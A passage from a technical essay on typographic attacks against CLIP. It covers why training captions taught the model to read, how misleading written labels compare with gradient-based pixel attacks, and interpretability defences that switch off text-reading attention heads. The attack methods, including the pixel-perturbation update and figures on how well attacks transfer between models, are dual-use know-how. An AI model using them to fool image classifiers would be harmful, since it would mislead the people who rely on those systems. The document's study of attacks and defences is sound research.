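None of these tests let CLIP choose the caption "a clock with a note that says taxi". Shah raised this objection in the *Alignment Newsletter*, and it applies to both the 1,000 ImageNet classes and SCAM's pairs. Researchers can't instruct CLIP to ignore the writing, because it only compares captions with pictures, and "ignore the text" would just become part of a caption. They can, however, change the list of captions.

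In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP a photograph of a cat with the word "dog" printed on it. CLIP chose the caption "an image of a dog" over "an image of a cat". They then added captions such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it", "an image of a dog with the word 'dog' written on it", and "an image of the word 'dog'", and CLIP chose correctly. They write that CLIP can almost entirely avoid typographic attacks when the captions are this informative, and they conclude that its image encoder isn't flawed and that the usual captions contain too little information.

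The first part of this conclusion doesn't follow from the test. Suppose an encoder just adds up the things that a picture or a caption contains, without any record of which are real and which are written. Let $c$ and $d$ be arrows of length 1, at right angles to each other, for "cat" and "dog". The photograph is then $c + r\,d$, where $r$ is the strength of the writing relative to the animal. The caption that mentions both is $c + d$. The cosine similarities of the photograph with "cat", "dog" and the full description are

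$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad \frac{1+r}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+r^2}}
$$

If the writing is twice as strong as the animal ($r = 2$), the scores for "cat", "dog" and the full description are 0.45, 0.89 and 0.95. "Dog" wins when the only options are "cat" and "dog", but the full description wins when it is included. The same happens for any $r$ between 1 and about 2.4. So an encoder that does not represent which of the two is written would fail the ordinary test and pass the improved one, just as CLIP did.

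A swapped caption, like the one suggested for the apple, would reveal such an encoder. "A dog with the word 'cat' written on it" also adds up to $c + d$, so it would get the same score, but it isn't among the options Cheng and colleagues describe.

They also used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a score, to compare different captions for the same photograph. "Cat" in a caption highlighted the animal's face, and "dog" highlighted the printed letters. When a caption contained "word" instead of "image", the highlighted area shifted towards the letters. This suggests that the difference between a thing and its written name has some effect on how CLIP matches captions, although a few highlighted images are weak evidence.

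Better captions helped less when the attacks were stronger. Qraitem and colleagues wrote captions that describe the added text, such as "an image of an adult person with the word 'Senton' on the top left", and used a captioning model to describe added graphics. These captions lowered success rates by at most 15%. The additions had been selected for their effectiveness, so this is a harder test than a single word on a cat. Still, the result is difficult to reconcile with the claim that informative captions nearly solve the problem.

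The missing caption explains why CLIP couldn't give the best description, but not why it ranked a false one above a true one. The list for the labelled apple included "Granny Smith", which was true, but CLIP preferred "iPod", which was false. SCAM's photographs of clocks also came with the correct option, "clock".

The best reply to this is probably that CLIP learned to predict what people write next to a picture, not what is true of it. If their captions often repeat the words in their pictures, "taxi" could be a sensible guess for a photograph with "taxi" written in it. On this view, the mistake lies partly in treating CLIP's ranking as an answer to the question of what the object is. (SCAM's templates also include "graffiti of a {}" and "a tattoo of a {}", which suit a written word better than "a photo of a {}" does, though they are only a few of the 32.)

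### How this differs from pixel-level attacks

Image classifiers had a well-known weakness long before CLIP. An attacker can change the pixels of a picture so slightly that nobody sees a difference, and the classifier will confidently give a different answer. To find the right change, the attacker calculates how each pixel affects the probability of the target class $t$, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that increases it, and repeats:

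$$
x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x P(t \mid x_k)
$$

Here $x_k$ is the picture after $k$ steps and $\eta$ is the step size. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort typically needed fewer than 100 steps to make CLIP assign the picture to any class he chose.

Writing a word on a picture changes a few percent of the pixels a lot, whereas a pixel-level attack changes nearly all of them by a tiny amount. Anyone can see the word and guess which wrong answer it will produce, but the pixel changes look like faint noise, if they are visible at all. The calculation above also requires the network's internal weights, which aren't needed to write a word. Qraitem and colleagues point out that misleading text and logos work because of what the models learned from web data, and that an attacker can find them just by querying a model. Texts and graphics they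 found with one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another.

The contrast between written-word and pixel-level attacks is less sharp than this suggests. Some pixel-level attacks don't need the model's weights, because they query the model or compute the changes on a different one. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* finds that CLIP is more vulnerable to these attacks than standard classifiers are. Fort also found that a pixel-level change that makes CLIP assign an image to one class works for related descriptions of that class too. So both kinds of attack can move an image towards a meaning, but a written word also has that meaning for people.

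Written words and pixel changes can also override each other in the same picture. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort added a sticker saying "bird" to a picture of a dog, which made CLIP answer "bird", and then changed the pixels to make it answer "frog". He also alternated between "truck" stickers and pixel changes aimed at "dog", and CLIP's answer tended to match whichever he had applied last. Adding correct labels raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%, but didn't protect the pictures against pixel changes.

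Fort then restricted the pixel changes to certain parts of the picture. In one example, a "deer" sticker had made CLIP classify a bird as a deer. Changing pixels across the whole picture made CLIP 98% confident that it showed an automobile, and changing only those outside the sticker made it 96% confident. When he changed only the sticker, the attack often failed, and CLIP could still read the word to some extent. He thinks this may be because the sticker is small, which seems plausible, since fewer pixels can be changed.

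In another of these examples the target was "ship", and CLIP's answer moved partway back towards "bird", the photograph's actual subject. Fort thinks the changes made the word harder to read and so weakened its effect on the answer. If he is right, the picture's embedding contained evidence for the bird all along, but the word outweighed it.

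## Training data: why CLIP learned to read

OpenAI did not set out to teach CLIP to read, so the weight the model gives to written words must come from its training pairs. Suppose a batch contains the cover of a novel, captioned with the title and the author's name. If the cover shows a lighthouse, as many do, the picture does little to single out the right caption among 32,768, but the printed title is enough on its own. A network that can read the title lowers its loss, and web pages are full of book covers, posters, packaging and advertisements.

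The contrastive objective would reward CLIP for distinguishing a written name from the thing it names only in particular cases. For example, a batch might contain a photo of a dog captioned "our dog Rex" and a photo of a gate captioned "beware of the dog sign", and confusing the two would increase the loss. How strongly training pushes a network to make this distinction depends on how common such pairs are compared with pairs in which the writing in the image reveals the caption.

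### How often captions repeat the writing

OpenAI has not released its 400 million pairs, so researchers have mostly studied LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion pairs from the web. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program over the whole collection and found writing in 54.6% of the images. In 61% of those, or a third of all the images, the caption contained at least one of the words in the picture. (The paper's introduction puts this at over 90%, but its own counts give 61%.)

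They also measured how much of each caption the picture repeats. If $C$ is the set of words in the caption and $W$ the set of words that the program found in the picture, the share is

$$
r = \frac{|C \cap W|}{|C|}
$$

A bottle with "vintage" on its label and the caption "vintage wine" has $r = 0.5$. On average, $r$ was 15% over all images and 28% over those with writing. The program misreads some words, and counting near-matches to allow for this roughly doubles both figures. Any shared word counts, even "the", so some of the overlap is trivial.

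In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand. The sample is tiny, but it is more informative about the incentive to read.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The scene, with no writing in the picture | 46.7% |
| The scene, while the writing is unrelated | 9.8% |
| Both the scene and the writing | 19.1% |
| Only the writing | 20.7% |
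| Nothing | 3.7% |

When the scene and the writing conflicted, the writing was the better guide to the caption about two times in three (20.7% against 9.8%). The writing's advantage may be larger than this, because much of the unrelated writing is things like website names, which a network could learn to ignore. So a network that has to guess captions will usually do better by trusting the writing over the object.

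LAION-2B isn't a neutral sample of the web, however. Its makers kept only pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28, and CLIP tends to score a pair higher when the picture contains words from its caption. Lin and colleagues painted over these shared words and measured the similarity again. It fell to an average of 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they painted over similarly shaped areas chosen without regard to the words. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before comparing captions, so a drop of 0.035 cuts the odds of the true caption against any other caption by a factor of about 33. The new average is also close to the cut-off, so many of these pairs would probably not be in the collection without their writing.

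Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the count on CC12M, a smaller collection whose makers selected image-caption pairs by fixed rules, without using CLIP. There, 37% of the images contained writing, and 6% of caption words appeared in the images, or 17% counting near-matches. Web captions do repeat words visible in their images, but filtering with CLIP seems to have made this considerably more common in LAION. The rates in OpenAI's data could be higher or lower than these.

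### Training with and without the writing

To test whether such captions cause models to read, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP and BLIP models from scratch on different selections of LAION. BLIP can answer questions about pictures. Each selection below has 3 million image-caption pairs.

| Training pairs | CLIP, ImageNet accuracy | BLIP, ordinary picture questions | BLIP, questions that require reading |
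|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% | 71.1% | 15.4% |
| No writing in the picture | 22.8% | 71.2% | 13.7% |
| Writing in every picture | 7.1% | 68.9% | 19.1% |
| Writing in every picture, none of it in the caption | 19.3% | 71.1% | 14.0% |
| Writing in every picture, caption made up entirely of it | 1.2% | 66.2% | 18.5% |

The fourth row separates the effect of writing in pictures from the effect of captions that repeat it. Pictures with writing in them did almost no harm to CLIP's recognition of objects when the captions ignored the writing. When the captions consisted only of words from the picture, CLIP learned almost nothing about objects, since random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would already give 0.1% accuracy. Models trained on text-heavy pairs were also better at matching a picture of a word with the typed word. The models in the table are small and far less accurate than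 OpenAI's, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a full training run.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues removed every picture with detectable writing from LAION-2B, kept the best 107 million pairs and trained a CLIP model on them. Its average similarity between a picture of a word and the typed word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a version trained on all of LAION-2B. It reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% and 66.6%, but it had a quarter of OpenAI's data and about a twentieth of LAION's. The objective was the same in all three cases, so it doesn't make a network read unless the pairs reward reading. (A score of 0.163 doesn't prove that the model can't read at all, since some writing slipped past the filter.)

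Maini and colleagues wanted to remove pictures linked to their captions only by writing, such as book covers, but keep those also linked by what they show, such as wine bottles. Their method covers the writing in each picture with the surrounding colour, uses an existing CLIP model to score how well the result matches the caption, and drops the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. The new model trains on the original pictures from the other half. In their sample of 500 pairs, the method dropped 95 of the 103 linked only by writing, but also about half of those linked by both writing and what the picture shows. On a pool of 64 million pairs, with the same amount of computation, filtering raised one model's ImageNet accuracy from 20.4% to 25.8%. Dropping every picture whose writing matched its caption gave 23.1%, and keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 20.1%, slightly worse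 than no filtering.

The researchers also estimated how each kind of image-caption pair affects accuracy by adding such pairs to a small training set. Pairs whose caption matched only the writing in the image lowered accuracy about as much as pairs with the wrong caption. But the researchers made the writing-only pairs by printing a caption over an unrelated picture, so each one was in effect a typographic attack with the attacker's answer marked as correct. Real book covers are rarely that misleading, so they probably lower accuracy less.

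The evidence suggests that reading better doesn't make an encoder easier to fool. Encoders trained on LAION-2B match pictures of words with typed words more closely than OpenAI's do, yet they resisted SCAM's handwritten notes much better. Similarities from different models aren't strictly comparable, but an attack's success probably depends on the balance between the evidence for the word and the evidence for the object, and a network can be good at recognizing both. *Not What You Asked For* notes that SigLIP, which also learns from web captions but has a different objective, remains vulnerable too.

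### Reading comes late

Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that CLIP learns to read late in training, although reading seems like an easy way to match captions. They trained CLIP models on up to 1.28 billion image-caption pairs, saved 32 versions of each during training, and tested them on 3,000 captions. Each caption came with an ordinary picture of the scene and a picture of the caption written out as text. They counted a model as able to read if, given the picture of a written caption, it picked the matching typed caption out of all 3,000.

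Object recognition improved steadily from the start. Reading stayed near chance until the models had seen about 200 million pairs and then rose sharply, whatever the planned length of training. Park and colleagues compared 114 public CLIP-type encoders, including SigLIP models, and found a similar pattern, with reading appearing abruptly among models with around 40% ImageNet accuracy. Part of the abruptness may come from the test, in which a model scores only if it ranks the right caption above 2,999 others, so a gradual improvement can look like a jump.

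The researchers suggest that the contrastive objective favours general meaning first and symbols later. Reading may also be hard to learn. A network has to recognise small shapes in many fonts and link thousands of spellings to typed words before reading helps it match captions, whereas a rough sense of "beach" helps immediately. If so, reading is an easy way to match captions only after a network has learned it, which makes Lin and colleagues' word "shortcut" a little misleading.

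The same study tested whether models could match an image of a written caption with a picture of the scene it describes. This ability appeared later still. The models found the right picture less than 10% of the time, compared with over 70% for the matching typed caption. A larger model found the right picture about 20% of the time. Chance is 0.03%, so the models do link writing to scenes, but much more weakly than they link writing to typed text. The training would lead us to expect this, because the objective never compares two pictures. A photo of a playground and a picture of the word "playground" can only become similar by both resembling the same captions.

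Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, had already found that OpenAI's image encoder matches pictures of words with photographs of what they name far better than chance, though less accurately than CLIP matches typed words with photographs. CLIP could also match pictures of random letter strings with the same strings in typed form. It had almost certainly never seen those strings, so it must be able to spell out words as well as recognise familiar ones. This fits the earlier evidence that both spelling and meaning play a part in typographic attacks.

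### Which writing CLIP can read

If captions taught CLIP to read, it should be best at reading the kinds of writing in images that captions repeat. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in the original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, that CLIP read digitally rendered words best and did noticeably worse on handwritten digits and on house numbers photographed from the street. They also rendered sentences as images and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings to predict each sentence's sentiment. The classifier was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the best language models at the time, but CLIP was evidently extracting some meaning from whole written sentences.

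CLIP connected some French and German words with their meanings but apparently no words in non-Latin scripts. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues wondered whether more Latin-script text had got through the training data's English filter, or whether a network that knows an alphabet needs only a little data to learn another language that uses it.

*Centurio* (2025) tested vision-language models on charts with labels in eleven languages, five in Latin script and six in other scripts. The models had to read the labels or say, for example, whether the bar with a given label was the largest. Models without special training in reading did well in English and the other Latin-script languages but were close to random in the rest. Giving the image encoder such training helped, but a large gap remained even when the researchers doubled the share of training data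 for languages in non-Latin scripts. They suspect that closing it would take orders of magnitude more pictures with text in those scripts. The charts test reading more than meaning, and they test a whole vision-language model, so the results only partly confirm what Goh and colleagues saw in CLIP.

This evidence suggests that a note with the Japanese word for "pear" would affect CLIP's answer about an apple much less than a note in English would. A person who can't read Japanese has the same limit, so it doesn't suggest that CLIP's concepts are foreign.

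### Image models trained without captions

Some methods train networks on pictures alone. DINOv2 trains a network to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly, and MAE hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Neither uses captions, so neither rewards the network for converting a word in a picture into text.

Models trained on images alone used to do poorly on tasks that involve text, but they had also learned from different images than CLIP. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by training DINOv2 models on the images from a two-billion-pair collection and CLIP models on the same images with their captions. The researchers then connected each frozen image encoder to the same language model and asked questions about pictures. On questions about text and charts, CLIP scored 36.1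 and a DINOv2 model of the same size scored 26.8. The DINOv2 model reached 33.2 when trained only on the half of the images that contained text, and 40.4, higher than CLIP, when trained only on the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents.

So a network can learn the shapes of letters and words without captions, but it needs captions, or something like them, to connect a word with the thing it names. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the language model and the small adapter in front of it, which had learned from text, supplied that connection. The study measured reading, not typographic attacks, so we don't know how often a misleading note would change these models' answers.

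Training without captions might still create some of the association between written words and objects that makes the attacks possible. If one crop of a picture shows an iPod and another shows the name on its box, DINOv2's training pushes the model to represent the two crops similarly. This effect is presumably much weaker than with captions, and it could be tested by comparing a caption-free model's responses to written words with its responses to the things they name.

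Fan and colleagues also measured how closely the arrangement of pictures in their models matched the arrangement of the corresponding captions in language models trained without pictures. The match improved with more varied images and, above all, with more images. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this sort of convergence, which doesn't depend on captions but still depends on people, who took the photographs and wrote the words that appear in many of them.

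### A foreign task or a foreign concept

The data studies support the view that CLIP mistakes an apple labeled "iPod" for an iPod because, when the writing and the scene disagree, the writing is usually the better clue to the caption. A person paid to guess captions would also learn to follow the writing, but could still tell fruit from electronics. CLIP's mistake would then show that its task is foreign to us, while leaving open whether its concepts are.

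This explanation accounts well for zero-shot classification but less well for the linear probes, which written words also fooled although the probes matched no captions. (As before, the probes may simply have had too little chance to learn to discount writing.)

The reply to the innocent explanation is that a network's concepts are whatever its task has made useful. People have strong reasons to distinguish an apple from the word "apple", since they can eat only the fruit. CLIP's training rewards the distinction only when two captions in a batch depend on it. If that happens rarely, CLIP may have learned a category in which the word and the fruit count as nearly the same thing. The foreign task would then explain why the concept is foreign, not show that it is humanlike. The LAION experiments give this reply some support, because changing the captions changed what the networks learned about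 objects as well as how they answered. But a network trained with the same objective on a different selection of pictures learned much less about written words, so the merging of names and things, if it occurred, isn't an inevitable result of learning from captions.

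## Interventions inside the network: can word and object be separated?

If training had completely merged iPods with their written name, cancelling the note's effect would also make CLIP worse at recognising iPods. Several teams have tried to cancel it by changing the captions, the embeddings or the network's inner workings, and most kept nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary pictures. So the merger is probably incomplete. How incomplete it is depends on what a written word adds to the embedding.

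Let $a$ and $p$ be arrows of length 1 for "apple" and "iPod", at right angles to each other, and suppose the labelled apple has the embedding

$$
v = 0.6\,a + 0.8\,p
$$

The picture's cosine similarity is 0.6 with the caption "apple" and 0.8 with "iPod", so CLIP answers "iPod". The apple is still fully represented, and subtracting the "iPod" component, $0.8\,p$, leaves a vector that points exactly at "apple". As with the cat labelled "dog", a caption that mentions both would score higher than either, here $1.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.99$. In this case the network has merely added the two pieces of evidence.

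But $v$ would describe a photograph of an apple beside a real iPod equally well. If the note pushes the embedding in exactly the direction that a real iPod does, nothing that works from the embedding can tell the two photographs apart. But the note might push partly towards $p$ and partly along a third direction, $s$, which represents written letters and which a device would not produce. If the embedding were $0.6\,a + 0.64\,p + 0.48\,s$, for instance, "iPod" would still score higher, by 0.64 to 0.60, but the embedding would also show that the picture contains writing.

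### Undoing the attack with different captions

Changing the captions can show which of these is closer to the truth. Suppose a written word contributes exactly $r$ times what the thing itself contributes. Write $A$ and $B$ for the contributions of two things, and $t_A$ and $t_B$ for the embeddings of their captions. On unlabelled pictures the right caption wins by the margins

$$
x = (t_A - t_B)\cdot A, \qquad y = (t_B - t_A)\cdot B
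$$

and both are positive. A picture of $A$ with the name of $B$ on it points along $A + rB$, so the right caption wins only if $x > ry$. For a picture of $B$ labelled $A$, the condition is $y > rx$. Multiplying the two gives $xy > r^2xy$, so both can hold only if $r < 1$. By the same reasoning, if both attacks succeed, $r$ must be at least 1. New captions change $x$ and $y$ but not $r$. So if the old captions fall for both attacks, and new ones resist both and still name the unlabelled pictures correctly, the word and the thing can't be contributing the same arrow.

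The method in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* amounts to a change of captions. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau trained a matrix $W$ that turns CLIP's embeddings, which have 512 numbers in the version they used, into shorter ones. They built the training examples from ImageNet photographs, each with a random word or nonsense string printed on it. Training rewarded $W$ for bringing the photograph with the string close to the same photograph without it, and for moving it away from the typed string. They called the result "forget to spell". They applied $W$ to pictures and captions alike, and since

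$$
(Wv)\cdot(Wt) = v\cdot(W^{T}W\,t)
$$

this ranks the captions just as a new set of captions would on the old picture embeddings.

On 180 photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. CLIP also nearly lost the ability to read, and its score for matching pictures of real words with the same words typed fell from 76.3% to 1.4%. The researchers trained another matrix, with a 64-number output, for the opposite purpose. With it, CLIP matched 91.9% of the word pictures but correctly named 0.2% of ImageNet photographs, which is close to guessing among 1,000 classes. Reading and recognising objects therefore rely on largely different parts of the embedding.

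The forgetting matrix lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%, and raised it on photographs with printed strings only from 33.0% to 40.6%. Either some of what a word contributes overlaps with what objects contribute, or the training didn't find the best matrix. The results are averages, and the paper gives no figures for swapped pairs such as an apple labelled "iPod" and an iPod labelled "apple". The argument about $r$ therefore applies to these results only if the corrected cases include such pairs, which seems likely for gains this large but isn't certain.

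Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix learns an artificial word that goes in front of the class name in every caption, without changing the picture embeddings. When Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues tested it for *Dyslexify* on a large OpenCLIP model, accuracy on the same sticky-note photographs rose from 50.6% to 82.8%. Gains on two other sets of typographic attacks were smaller, about 8 and 10 percentage points. Since one learned word was enough to recover many of the objects, the picture embeddings must already have contained information about them.

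### Dyslexify: finding the heads that read

*Dyslexify* looks for where the word enters the embedding. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the picture and an extra list, the class token, which collects information from the patches and becomes the embedding. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between these lists, and a small network that then reworks each list separately.

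At every layer of five OpenCLIP models, the researchers trained two probes on the class token, one to name the object in a picture and the other to name the wrong class printed at a random place on it. The pictures came from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly through the first half of the network, then improved abruptly, reaching more than 99% accuracy at the last layer. Attention heads tended to raise the accuracy of both probes, while the small networks between them tended to lower it, so the researchers searched for the heads that carry information about the word.

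To find heads that favour writing, they took 10,000 photographs with little text in them and added words along the two bottom rows of patches. For a head $h$, let $A_t(x)$ be the attention that the class token gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$, and let $\mathbb{1}(t)$ be 1 if the patch contains writing and 0 otherwise. The typographic attention score is

$$
T_h = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}(t)\,A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}
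$$

Dividing by the number of pictures gives the average share of the head's attention that falls on writing. In a 14-by-14 grid of patches, the two bottom rows cover a seventh of the picture, so a head that spread its attention evenly would average about 14%. Most heads in the smallest model showed no particular preference for writing. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the layers, and the word probe's accuracy rose sharply only after those layers.

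Because the added words were always at the bottom, the score alone can't distinguish a head that attends to writing from one that attends to the bottom of pictures. But the top-scoring head does seem to attend to writing. It also gave more attention to the patches when the words were in random places. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its attention formed two clusters, and the pictures in the higher one contained incidental writing such as watermarks.

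Next, the researchers ranked the heads by score and went down the list, switching off one at a time. To switch off a head, they set what it adds to the class token to zero and left everything that passes between patches unchanged. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on the pictures with wrong names. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. In the end, eight of the 144 heads in the smallest model stayed off, and at most 10.1% of the heads in any model.

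They also tried a simpler defence for comparison, a text-recognition program that finds the writing in each picture and blurs it.

| OpenCLIP model | Ordinary pictures, original | Ordinary pictures, heads off | Wrong name printed, original | Wrong name printed, heads off | Wrong name printed, then blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
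| ViT-H | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurred letters still hide part of the object, so the improvement in the blurring column roughly measures how much the word itself reduced accuracy. Switching off the heads recovered 82–92% of that loss in four of the models and 67% in ViT-G. So a small share of the heads accounts for most of the word's influence on the answer, and the network recognises ordinary objects about as well without them.

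On three collections of typographic attacks, most of them photographs of sticky notes, switching off the heads also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and the collection. In a version of CLIP for judging skin lesions, a misleading label had cut accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

To check that these heads cause the mistakes, the researchers also turned them down gradually. A head divides its attention between the patches and the class token itself. They set the class token's share to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled the rest:

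$$
A^{\alpha} = \left[\alpha,\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\right]
$$

where $A^{*}$ is the head's attention to the patches. At $\alpha = 1$ the head passes nothing from the picture to the class token, and at $\alpha = 0$ it passes as much as it can. The attacks became less effective as $\alpha$ rose and more effective as it fell. This is stronger evidence than the probes give, because changing the heads changed the answer.

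The repaired models are much worse at reading. On a test of matching photographs of words to the correct word, ViT-L's accuracy fell from about 66% to 36%. Its remaining ability to read may explain some of the attacks that still succeed. The method also protects only the class token, so the lists for the individual patches, which many vision-language models use, still contain the word.

### Finding such heads by random sampling

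Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found heads with a similar role much more cheaply. Instead of testing accuracy after every change, they draw random directions in the space of a head's output. For a direction $u$, let $V_j$ be how far the content of patch $j$ points along $u$, and let $F$ be the average of $V_j$ over all patches, weighted by the head's attention $A_j$. If the head's raw attention score for patch $j$ (before the scores become shares) rises slightly, the output along $u$ changes at the rate

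$$
A_j\,(V_j - F)
$$

This is large when the head already attends to the patch and the patch has more of $u$ than average. The researchers average the positive values over the patches with writing to get $m^{+}$, and over the other patches to get $m^{-}$. The head's text score is $m^{+}/(m^{+}+m^{-})$, averaged over many directions and pictures. A score of 0.5 means no preference for writing. They switch off heads that score more than one standard deviation above the others in their layer by setting $\alpha$ to 1.

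The paper justifies the random directions by analogy with a lottery. Among enough random directions in a small space, some will line up with a concept such as "writing". But the final score is an average over all the directions, so it isn't clear how much the aligned ones contribute. The ranking may work mainly because the content of written patches stands out along many directions.

The search needs 1,280 pictures with added text and takes under a minute for each model. The comparison below averages results over five OpenCLIP models. RTA-100 contains 1,000 typographic attacks, and PAINT contains 110 photographs of objects with sticky notes. IN-100-Text contains ImageNet pictures to which an image-editing model added writing, for example as a neon sign or a billboard.

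| Defence | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's sticky notes | PAINT | IN-100-Text | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| *Dyslexify* | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

For this test, Liu and colleagues gave *Dyslexify* the same small sample of pictures that their own method used, so its figures are slightly lower than in its own paper. Their method isn't better for every model, since *Dyslexify* did better on PAINT with ViT-L. The rate at which models answered with the written word also fell, for example from 42.0% to 14.4% for ViT-H on RTA-100.

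The two methods don't seem to pick the same heads. Liu and colleagues looked only at the last fifth of each network's layers, but the head with the highest typographic attention score in the smallest model is in layer 6 of 12. Yet the two defences work about equally well on that model. The word probably reaches the class token by more than one route, or in several steps, and switching off either group of heads interrupts enough of them. If so, CLIP doesn't have a single module for reading.

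Both methods show that a word and an object reach the embedding by partly different routes. Rey and colleagues thought something similar happened in the human recordings, with pictures and written names reaching the same neurons from very different parts of the cortex. This makes the separation in CLIP seem less foreign. Separate routes can still lead to a single concept, so it also matters how close the word and the object are in the embedding.

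### How close a word lies to the thing it names

When Goh and colleagues compared pictures of written words, they found a similarity of about 0.98 for one pair before they subtracted the average word, and 0.52 for a closely related pair afterwards. If the two pairs behave alike, these figures show how much of the raw activity distinguishes words at all. Let the average have length 1 and let each word's own part have squared length $q$, at right angles to the average. Then

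$$
\frac{1 + 0.52\,q}{1 + q} = 0.98
$$

which gives $q \approx 0.04$. Only about 4% of the squared length belongs to the particular word, and the rest is common to any picture of black text on white.

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, used the same subtraction to compare words with objects. To find a direction for each word, they printed each of 200 class names on 96 photographs and subtracted the activity for the same photographs with a scrambled patch in place of the letters. They averaged the differences for each name, then subtracted the average over all the names. For each object class, they averaged the activity for about 50 photographs and subtracted the average over all 1,000 classes.

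In a small CLIP model, the average cosine similarity between a word's direction and the direction of the object it names was 0.237, where unrelated directions would average zero. At that similarity, only about 6% of the squared length of the word's direction lies along the object's. Ranking all 1,000 classes by their similarity to a word put the right class in the top ten for 85.5% of the words, and usually first. In this model, a written word and its object therefore have distinct directions, but these are much closer than chance.

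A similarity this low may seem to conflict with how easily a note changes CLIP's answer. But CLIP compares pictures with captions, not with other pictures, and a caption can lie between the word and the thing. If the picture of the word and the picture of the object were at right angles, a caption halfway between them would have a similarity of 0.71 with each. CLIP's training encourages this arrangement, because the same caption may go with an iPod in one picture and with the name on a box in another. (This can't be the whole explanation, because the word "trash" also fooled a linear probe that uses no captions.)

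The measurements come from the image encoder's last layer, before CLIP converts its output into the final embedding, so the similarity in the final embedding could be higher or lower. The directions also depend on which other words the researchers include in the average, so a different vocabulary can change whether two concepts appear to be neighbours in CLIP.

Spelling remains a strong influence. In the same CLIP model, the nearest neighbours of the written word "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch". Among 1,560 other words and invented strings, the ten nearest neighbours included a synonym for 20% of words and a word that differed by one letter for 85%. For language models that receive the words as typed text, the figures were roughly reversed, at 69–74% for synonyms and 21–26% for one-letter changes. CLIP arranges written words partly by shape, which is foreign to how people think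 about Porsches but not very surprising in a network that sees only pictures of the words.

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) got a more negative result in *Language-biased image classification*. They compared how CLIP's image encoder represents pictures with and without printed words. The words shifted CLIP's answers but did not change the representations in a way specific to the category they named. The researchers concluded that the encoder represents word forms differently from the things in pictures. Both results may be right, because this study examined intermediate layers, whereas Gjølbye and colleagues looked at the last one and averaged out the backgrounds. Without that averaging, a weak link between word and thing would be easy to miss among the many other differences between photographs.

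Gjølbye and colleagues' most surprising result is that a network trained without captions can connect a word with the thing it names. Fan and colleagues' results had suggested that this requires captions or something like them. In DINOv3-H, a successor to DINOv2 trained only on pictures, the similarity between words and things was 0.234, practically the same as in CLIP. It was 0.120 in the larger DINOv3-7B and close to zero in the older models without captions. The figure for DINOv3-H hardly changed (0.230) when the researchers calculated the objects' directions using only photographs without detectable writing. The model must have learned the connection from writing in its training pictures, which come mainly from public Instagram posts, but the researchers couldn't establish how.

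This weakens the case that matching captions ties words to things in CLIP, and gives some support to the idea that different learners arrive at similar concepts. But people wrote the words in those pictures too. The study doesn't test whether a misleading note would change DINOv3's answers.

### The gap between pictures and captions

Picture embeddings and caption embeddings lie in different regions, which is part of why sparse autoencoders found so few features shared by both. This could be mistaken for a separation between things and words. Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the two regions are completely separate, even though CLIP's training pulls matching pairs together. One simple measure of the gap, for $N$ pictures with embeddings $x_i$ and $N$ texts with embeddings $y_i$, is the distance between the two averages:

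$$
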